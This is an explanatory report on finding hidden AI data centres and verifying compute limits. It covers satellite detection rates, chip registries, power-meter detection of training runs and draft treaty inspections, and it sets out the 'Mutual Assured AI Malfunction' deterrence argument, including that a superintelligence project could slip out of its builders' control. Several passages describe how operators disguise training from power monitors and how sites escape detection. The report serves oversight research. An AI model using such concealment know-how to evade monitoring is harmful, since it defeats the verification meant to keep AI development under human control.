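A program that is right about 99 per cent of ordinary buildings sounds reliable, but in a wide search it would bury the few real finds in false alarms. Suppose a country has a million large buildings, ten of which are hidden AI data centres. The program recognises 90 per cent of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the ordinary buildings:

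real finds = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Inspectors would have to visit about 1,100 buildings for each real site. They could first apply a second test, such as a check of electricity records, and then a third, such as a check of who owns and works in the building. If each test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the others', the list would shrink quickly:

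| Buildings flagged by | Hidden sites | Ordinary buildings | Chance that a flagged building is a hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two tests | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| All three | 7 | 1 | 88% |

The rates are invented, but real searches have the same problem. Each extra test makes the list more reliable but misses some of the real sites, three of the ten in this example. The tests' mistakes are also likely to be related. A refrigerated warehouse has large cooling units and uses electricity steadily all night, so both the satellite program and the check of electricity records could wrongly flag it. The second test would then remove far fewer than 99 per cent of the false alarms.

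A tip can help more than a better program. If an informant narrows the search to one industrial district with 200 large buildings, a 1 per cent error rate produces only about two false alarms.

### From 100,000 chips to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examined what remains visible as a site shrinks. The main clue is the cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Conclusion |
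|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | As for 10,000, on a larger scale | Detectable; difficult to conceal, but a hidden site remains possible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a building of about 2,000 square metres | Mostly detectable if nobody conceals it; a hidden site remains possible |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Much harder to detect |
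| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Satellites and aircraft have nothing distinctive to look for |

Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so finding them at a small building can suggest a data centre. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 per cent of smaller ones. Even at 3 per cent, a million smaller buildings would include 30,000 with towers. Analysts could rule out many of these because their towers are small rooftop units, whereas a 10-megawatt data centre has tall rows of towers on the ground. A 1-megawatt data centre doesn't need cooling towers, so analysts couldn't find it this way.

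Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, Clymer's. It shows that researchers can detect sites of that size, but smaller ones may be detectable too. Intelligence agencies may do better with methods they do not publish. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that the effect of deliberate concealment is very uncertain. They consider only technical obstacles, but a government that cannot get permission to fly over a site or read its electricity records may be unable to find even a large one. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which are far more numerous than AI chips and much harder to track.

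The US rule on rented chips applies above about 758 H100s, which draw roughly 0.9 megawatts, less than a tenth of the size at which satellite detection works well. The US government therefore has little chance of finding violations by satellite and depends on suppliers and cloud companies to report who their customers are. Some proposed limits are even lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would place any cluster larger than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and use about 19 kilowatts, less than one of the illegal bitcoin mines that Malaysian police raid.

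### Registries, meters and informants

Investigators can also trace the chips, the electricity use or the people involved. These methods usually fail for different reasons than satellite images do, so agreement between them and the images is stronger evidence than several images of the same site.

A chip registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location. It is practical because few companies make the parts. TSMC makes almost all the processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten found a register of chip locations in seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements they reviewed. They expect tracking new chips to work for clusters of any size, because inspectors would follow each chip from the factory. But owners would have to declare the millions of chips sold before the registry began, and a dishonest owner could leave some out.

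Even an honest entry can go out of date if the owner moves the chip, but a location check can test it. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded request, and the chip returns a response that no other chip could produce. No signal travels faster than light, so a response within two milliseconds shows that the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. The check is useful only for chips with suitable security features and a network connection. If a chip does not respond, inspectors have a reason to ask the owner about it, but they don't know where it is.

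In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to be diverted to China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. The trackers went only into shipments under investigation. They can show that a shipment has gone to the wrong country, but they are not a general system for locating chips after installation.

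The legal basis for a location check depends largely on whether the chip has been sold yet. An exporting state can make the check a condition of an export licence, because it could refuse the sale. For chips already abroad, the owner would have to agree, or the host state would have to require the check under its own law. An owner might reasonably object that a chip that reports to a foreign government is a security risk.

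Electricity records show which customers use large amounts of power day and night. An electricity company can easily notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and chip factories use power in the same way as AI data centres, as do the 137 bitcoin mines identified by the US government. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Millions of business customers use about as much power as a 100-chip site. Malaysia could find bitcoin mines through electricity records mainly because the miners were stealing power.

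A site with its own power plant may not appear in the electricity company's accounts. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce, so they think a state might be able to generate that much in secret. They also warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel. Western governments had the same difficulty at Fordow, where early pictures showed digging but not its purpose.

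Whistleblowers and spies can explain what a tunnel is for. They matter more as sites get smaller, since one employee can expose a room that no satellite could pick out. But a smaller site also has fewer employees who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten rate human sources and documents as the only evidence still partly useful for a site of 100 H100-equivalents that isn't deliberately concealed. Baker and colleagues add that suppliers' records could reveal a hidden site, because a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips. They expect a well-hidden site whose staff keep its secrets to be hard to find by any of these methods.

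*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will make technical spying cheap and flood governments with disinformation. The CIA has an interest in that conclusion, but earlier cases partly support it. Tips led American officials to MineOne's land purchase and Singapore's police to the servers bound for Malaysia. Tips can be wrong, as UN inspectors learned at empty sites in Iraq in 2003, so someone still has to visit the building.

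### What a power meter can show about a known building

Sometimes everyone knows where a data centre is but disagrees about what it does. A government might declare that a site only answers users' requests (inference) while secretly training a new model there. Inspectors could ask for the site's computer logs, but the operator controls those. They could instead use their own meter on the electricity supply, which would not reveal the model's content.

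Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a regular cycle that a meter can detect. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate at high power, then use less while they exchange results. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive at different times and vary in length. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a program can pick out the training cycle from the power use of a whole site.

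The power use of a training run rises and falls in a rhythm, which drifts when, for instance, a chip overheats and slows the rest. A standard test that looks for a rhythm at one fixed speed found 98 per cent of perfectly steady runs, but only 23 per cent once the rhythm drifted moderately. To allow for drift, one detection program divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at different speeds in each. It then looks for one strong rhythm that continues from piece to piece and changes speed only gradually, a technique engineers first developed to follow submarines by sonar. When the operator was not hiding anything, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the recordings without a main training run.

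The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Electricity bills are far too coarse, so inspectors would need to install their own equipment, with the host state's consent.

A 1 per cent error rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive periods, which reduced false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days.

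Of eight tested ways to disguise training, only one hid a large share of it. In its strongest form it concealed 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, yet the program still detected 87 per cent of these runs within a day. Longer monitoring would have detected few of the rest. In small experiments, the disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent, and another version increased it by 267 per cent. A rich government might accept double the cost for a short, urgent project, but it would find the delay much harder to accept in a race to build the best model.

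These results are promising but preliminary, because the power recordings came from a computer model. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of the model on published measurements, but had to design the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real site. Measurements on actual chips are encouraging. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy using a probe on a chip's power cable, though inspectors would rarely get that close to the hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from an Nvidia chip, including some in which training was hidden among declared inference. Nobody has yet published a test of the site-level method on a working data centre.

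The program detects a regular beat, but processing a large batch of documents can produce one similar to that of training, so an alarm should lead to questions or an inspection before any accusation. If the agreement permits small training runs, inspectors must also judge how large a run is. Total electricity use gives only a loose limit on a run's size when the operator is being deceptive, a problem that *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines. A meter also cannot identify the customer, so it could not have shown whether the Amazon data centres that Iran attacked in March 2026 were working for the US military.

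## What proposed AI agreements would do about a hidden site

No AI agreement in force lets anyone inspect a suspected data centre in another country, but several research groups have proposed agreements that would. A draft by Scher and colleagues would require governments to declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and to open suspect sites to inspectors within 24 hours of an order. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. If either did, its rival would have to rely on intelligence, pressure or force. According to one influential argument, the threat of force alone could stop dangerous AI projects.

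### Where the US-China talks stand

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents when they met at the White House in September, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

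The presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Neither government has announced any duty to declare data centres or admit inspectors. The incident channel would at least let one side ask about a suspicious building before acting, but the other side would not have to answer.

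### Which chips governments would have to declare

Scher and three colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The institute expects superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. Their draft treaty would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

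The draft limits the total number of calculations used to train a model. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train.

The 16-chip limit follows from these numbers. If 16 H100s run at half their maximum 8-bit speed:

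16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

The owner of an undeclared cluster just within the limit could therefore finish a small run in a week but would need two years for a banned one. Larger clusters are much faster, and Scher and colleagues would have the authorities look for them first:

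| H100-equivalents | Time to reach the banned level | When authorities should have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This timetable is longer than the 120 days the treaty text gives governments to find and register every covered cluster. Many honest governments would miss that deadline, so for the first two years or so, an unregistered cluster of 30 chips would be weak evidence that its host state was cheating.

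Each entry in the register would give the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips. Owners would need permission to move them and would have to give 14 days' notice. The duty to declare chips covers any group of them in one place, apparently even if they are still in boxes, so a company in Megaspeed's position could not excuse an undeclared stock by saying it was in storage. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. This rule should prevent the problem that arose when Iraq destroyed its biological weapons in secret and could never prove it.

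Other proposals set higher limits. Among the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would start regulating clusters at 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would start at 10¹⁸. At the H100's 16-bit speed, those limits correspond to about 100 and 1,000 chips. Even a 1,000-chip cluster is well below the size at which satellites reliably find data centres.

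### Finding what nobody declared

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors cannot attach a sensor to a machine they have not found, so finding a hidden site depends heavily on the last three. These need no new technology, so governments could start using them soon. It is unclear how well they would work, particularly against small sites with few staff. Baker and colleagues' plan covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which is an easier task than the one Scher and colleagues take on.

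*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. Eight target covert projects, and Scher ranks whistleblowers first among them. One suggested model is the US financial regulator's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That model would need changes, because a government that hides a data centre is unlikely to pay a fine that could fund the rewards. Other governments would have to fund them, and the accused state would call them bribes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead offers informants and their families asylum, and makes punishing them a breach.

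Some research would escape these measures. Scher cites an analysis finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the technical innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight is half the draft's limit, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Researchers would still need more chips to test whether an idea works at full scale, which would make them easier to catch.

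### Challenge inspections

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspect site at another government's request. Scher and colleagues took theirs from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Under Article IX, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state must allow it. The inspectorate must give at least 12 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country.

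An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's executive council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.

Scher and colleagues reverse this rule:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request an inspection | Any member | Any member |
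| What happens if the council cannot agree | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Can the accused state block it? | No | Yes, if it sits on the council |
| Who chooses the inspectors | The head of the inspectorate | Accuser and accused must both approve them |

The AI council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues say this reflects where power over AI lies, and neither country would be likely to join without a veto. But the veto would make the inspection power weakest in the two countries where a hidden project would matter most. Either member could veto an inspection without breaching the treaty, whereas a state that refused entry after the council had ordered an inspection would be in breach.

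If the accused state lost its vote on a council made up of only the United States and China, either country could order inspections in the other on its own authority. The chemical weapons rule would be workable with a larger council that included several governments neither country controls. Scher (2026) mentions another possibility, an international judge who could issue search warrants and whose appointment the host state had accepted in advance.

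The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. In the earlier hypothetical search of a million buildings, two tests left 108 suspects, eight of them actual hidden sites. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need more than five years to check them all. A third test left only eight suspects, which inspectors could visit within months.

### Protecting secrets

A government that complies with a treaty may still have secrets to protect from its rivals. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, and the state can propose alternatives to full access. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The inspectors record how much access and cooperation they received, so others can judge whether the state used secrecy as an excuse.

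The same approach would work for a data centre. Inspectors could count the chips, read serial numbers and measure the power supply while the operator kept its models and its customers' data out of sight. They would need to see more only if they had to find out what the chips had been used for.

Scher and colleagues' draft is less careful with information after it has been collected. Inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the treaty's technical staff must give the United States and China everything they receive, unfiltered. That might include declarations and monitoring data from dozens of countries. US intelligence reportedly exploited the UN inspections in Iraq, so other governments would have good reason to object.

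### Why a power to inspect may go unused

No government has requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty (Scher 2026), although Syria repeatedly gave other members reason to. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions why they chose one of the targets.

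The treaty's terms suggest some reasons for the reluctance. The accuser must submit the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a source. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state gains a public success, and an accuser that has abused the right may have to pay some of the costs. Before requesting an inspection, members can also ask questions, which the accused state must answer within ten days. In Syria, the three governments wanted to establish facts and also to punish the use of chemical weapons, which no inspection can do.

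An inspection power that has never been used may still deter governments from hiding a plant, though nobody can measure that effect. But after almost 30 years without a request, the first would look like an extraordinary accusation, which makes it harder for any government to go first. An AI agreement could avoid this by having inspectors visit a few randomly chosen sites every year, so that a visit would not imply suspicion of the host.

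### A suspect warehouse

Suppose a member state outside the council has a warehouse that its tenant describes as a cold store. It draws 2.4 megawatts, enough for about 2,000 H100s. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the case might go like this:

| Step | Evidence | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | An electrician reports seeing AI servers inside | The treaty's technical staff | Look for other evidence |
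| Corroboration | Satellite images show large cooling units; a distributor's records show that the tenant bought 2,000 H100s, and nobody has declared them | A neighbouring government | Raise a formal concern |
| Clarification | The host state says the tenant resold the chips, but has no invoices | The neighbouring government | Request an inspection |
| Authorisation | All of the above | The United States and China, which must both agree | Order the inspection |
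| Inspection | Chips, serial numbers, power readings and computer logs | The inspectors | Report what they found |
| Finding | The inspectors' report and the host's reply | The United States and China | Declare a violation, or close the case |
| Response | The finding, and what the host has done since | The council; each member for its own sanctions or use of force | Choose a penalty |

The sales record is the most useful evidence before the inspection. The electrician could be mistaken, and a real cold store would also have large cooling units, but it would not need 2,000 AI chips.

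Asking the host for an explanation first delays the inspection. The host has five days to respond and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's order, so six days could pass even if the council decided at once. A banned training run on 2,000 H100s could finish in slightly less time than that. The tenant could also use the five days to empty the building, because other members may search vehicles leaving the site only once the council has ordered the inspection. The draft lets a member go straight to the council, and the neighbour probably should do so in this case.

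The response should depend on what the inspectors find. If the building is only a cold store for fish, the matter would end there. If it holds two thousand chips in boxes, the owner would have breached the duty to declare them, and the sensible remedy would be to register the chips and move them to a monitored site. If the chips were training a model above the legal limit, the owner would be presumed under the draft to be trying to build superintelligence.

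The hardest inspection result to respond to would be an empty hall with new power cables and marks on the floor where racks might have stood. Inspectors would not know whether the chips had gone to another hidden site, to a lawful buyer or out of the country. The council could reasonably order interviews and a search for the serial numbers, but it would have no good grounds for an attack without a known target.

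If the warehouse were in China or the United States, the case would probably end at authorisation.

### How much evidence an attack should need

If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of the chips and military strikes.

A member may act alone, without waiting for the council, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is breaking the treaty's limits in order to build superintelligence, or is about to. It must try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in an emergency. It must also state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

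The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for an attack, but defines neither. In practice the two standards could be almost the same, even though a mistaken inspection wastes a day and embarrasses the accuser, while a mistaken strike on the cold store could kill the people working there and start a war. A better rule would allow force only after inspectors had confirmed a serious violation or the host had blocked them, with a narrow exception for strong evidence that a dangerous training run was already in progress. A lost council vote should count as blocking only if the accused state cast the veto.

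Scher and colleagues defend their version on the grounds that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it thinks its survival requires, so they would rather write down the limits than leave them unspoken. This is a fair argument between members, who would have accepted the terms, but the draft also allows attacks on countries that never signed and would keep the protection of the UN Charter. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, which normally requires an armed attack or at least an imminent one, and a training run would be hard to classify as either.

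### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states can deter one another without such a treaty. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has five premises:

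1. A state that built superintelligence first could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all.
2. Its rivals would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival and would try to stop it.
3. They could learn about the project in time, mainly through espionage.
4. They could disable it, beginning with covert sabotage and moving up to open cyberattacks and, if necessary, strikes on data centres.
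5. The state could not protect the project at an acceptable cost.

If all five hold, a government that expects its rivals to wreck such a project has little reason to begin one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

The Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 support part of the fourth premise, because they showed that a state can hit data centres with fairly cheap weapons. They are not evidence that a state could find a hidden site or that the threat of attack would stop anyone from building one.

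Detection is the weakest point, because a state cannot sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that spies can watch the people and companies involved as well as the buildings. They also expect a giant underground data centre to take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, which would give rivals years to notice and interfere. Fordow partly supports their argument, since Western intelligence services found that plant long before it was finished.

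The reply is persuasive for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, but that number may fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, work that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 370 in three years:

10,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 370

A cluster of that size would fit in an ordinary commercial building. The estimate describes past progress in language models and may not hold in the future, but if the trend continued, deterrence would weaken over time.

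A second problem is setting the threshold for an attack. In nuclear deterrence, the event that triggers retaliation is hard to miss, since missiles are in the air or have landed. Here a government would have to strike first, based on a judgement about someone else's software. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about AI systems that advance AI research largely by themselves, in an accelerating loop, but there may be no clear moment when this starts. Scher (2026) reports that the leading companies are already working to automate their research and that people remain important to it. A government that waited for unmistakable proof might act too late, but it might attack ordinary software development if it acted early.

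A numerical limit such as 10²⁴ operations is cruder, but both sides would know what it was, and in that respect a treaty would make deterrence work better.

Critics also fear escalation, since a state whose data centre has been bombed may retaliate, and the states most likely to be involved have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that sabotage can start small and that strikes would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These steps would help, but covert sabotage may fail to deter, because a company whose training run keeps failing may not know whether the cause is an enemy or a software fault.

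Sabotage is also less useful once a model has been trained. Destroying the building can halt a training run in progress, but a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another site in hours. Like Iran's enriched uranium, and unlike Syria's reactor, it can be moved. An attacker would therefore have to act before training was complete, when the evidence about what the model could do was weakest.

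For the threat to work, a government that holds back must also be able to show that it has done so. If it cannot prove that its warehouse is a cold store, it may be attacked anyway, so it gains little by holding back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise this and suggest that AI systems could carry out some inspections without revealing the host's secrets. The inspected state would have to trust the software, and its rivals would have to trust that the state had shown the software every building.
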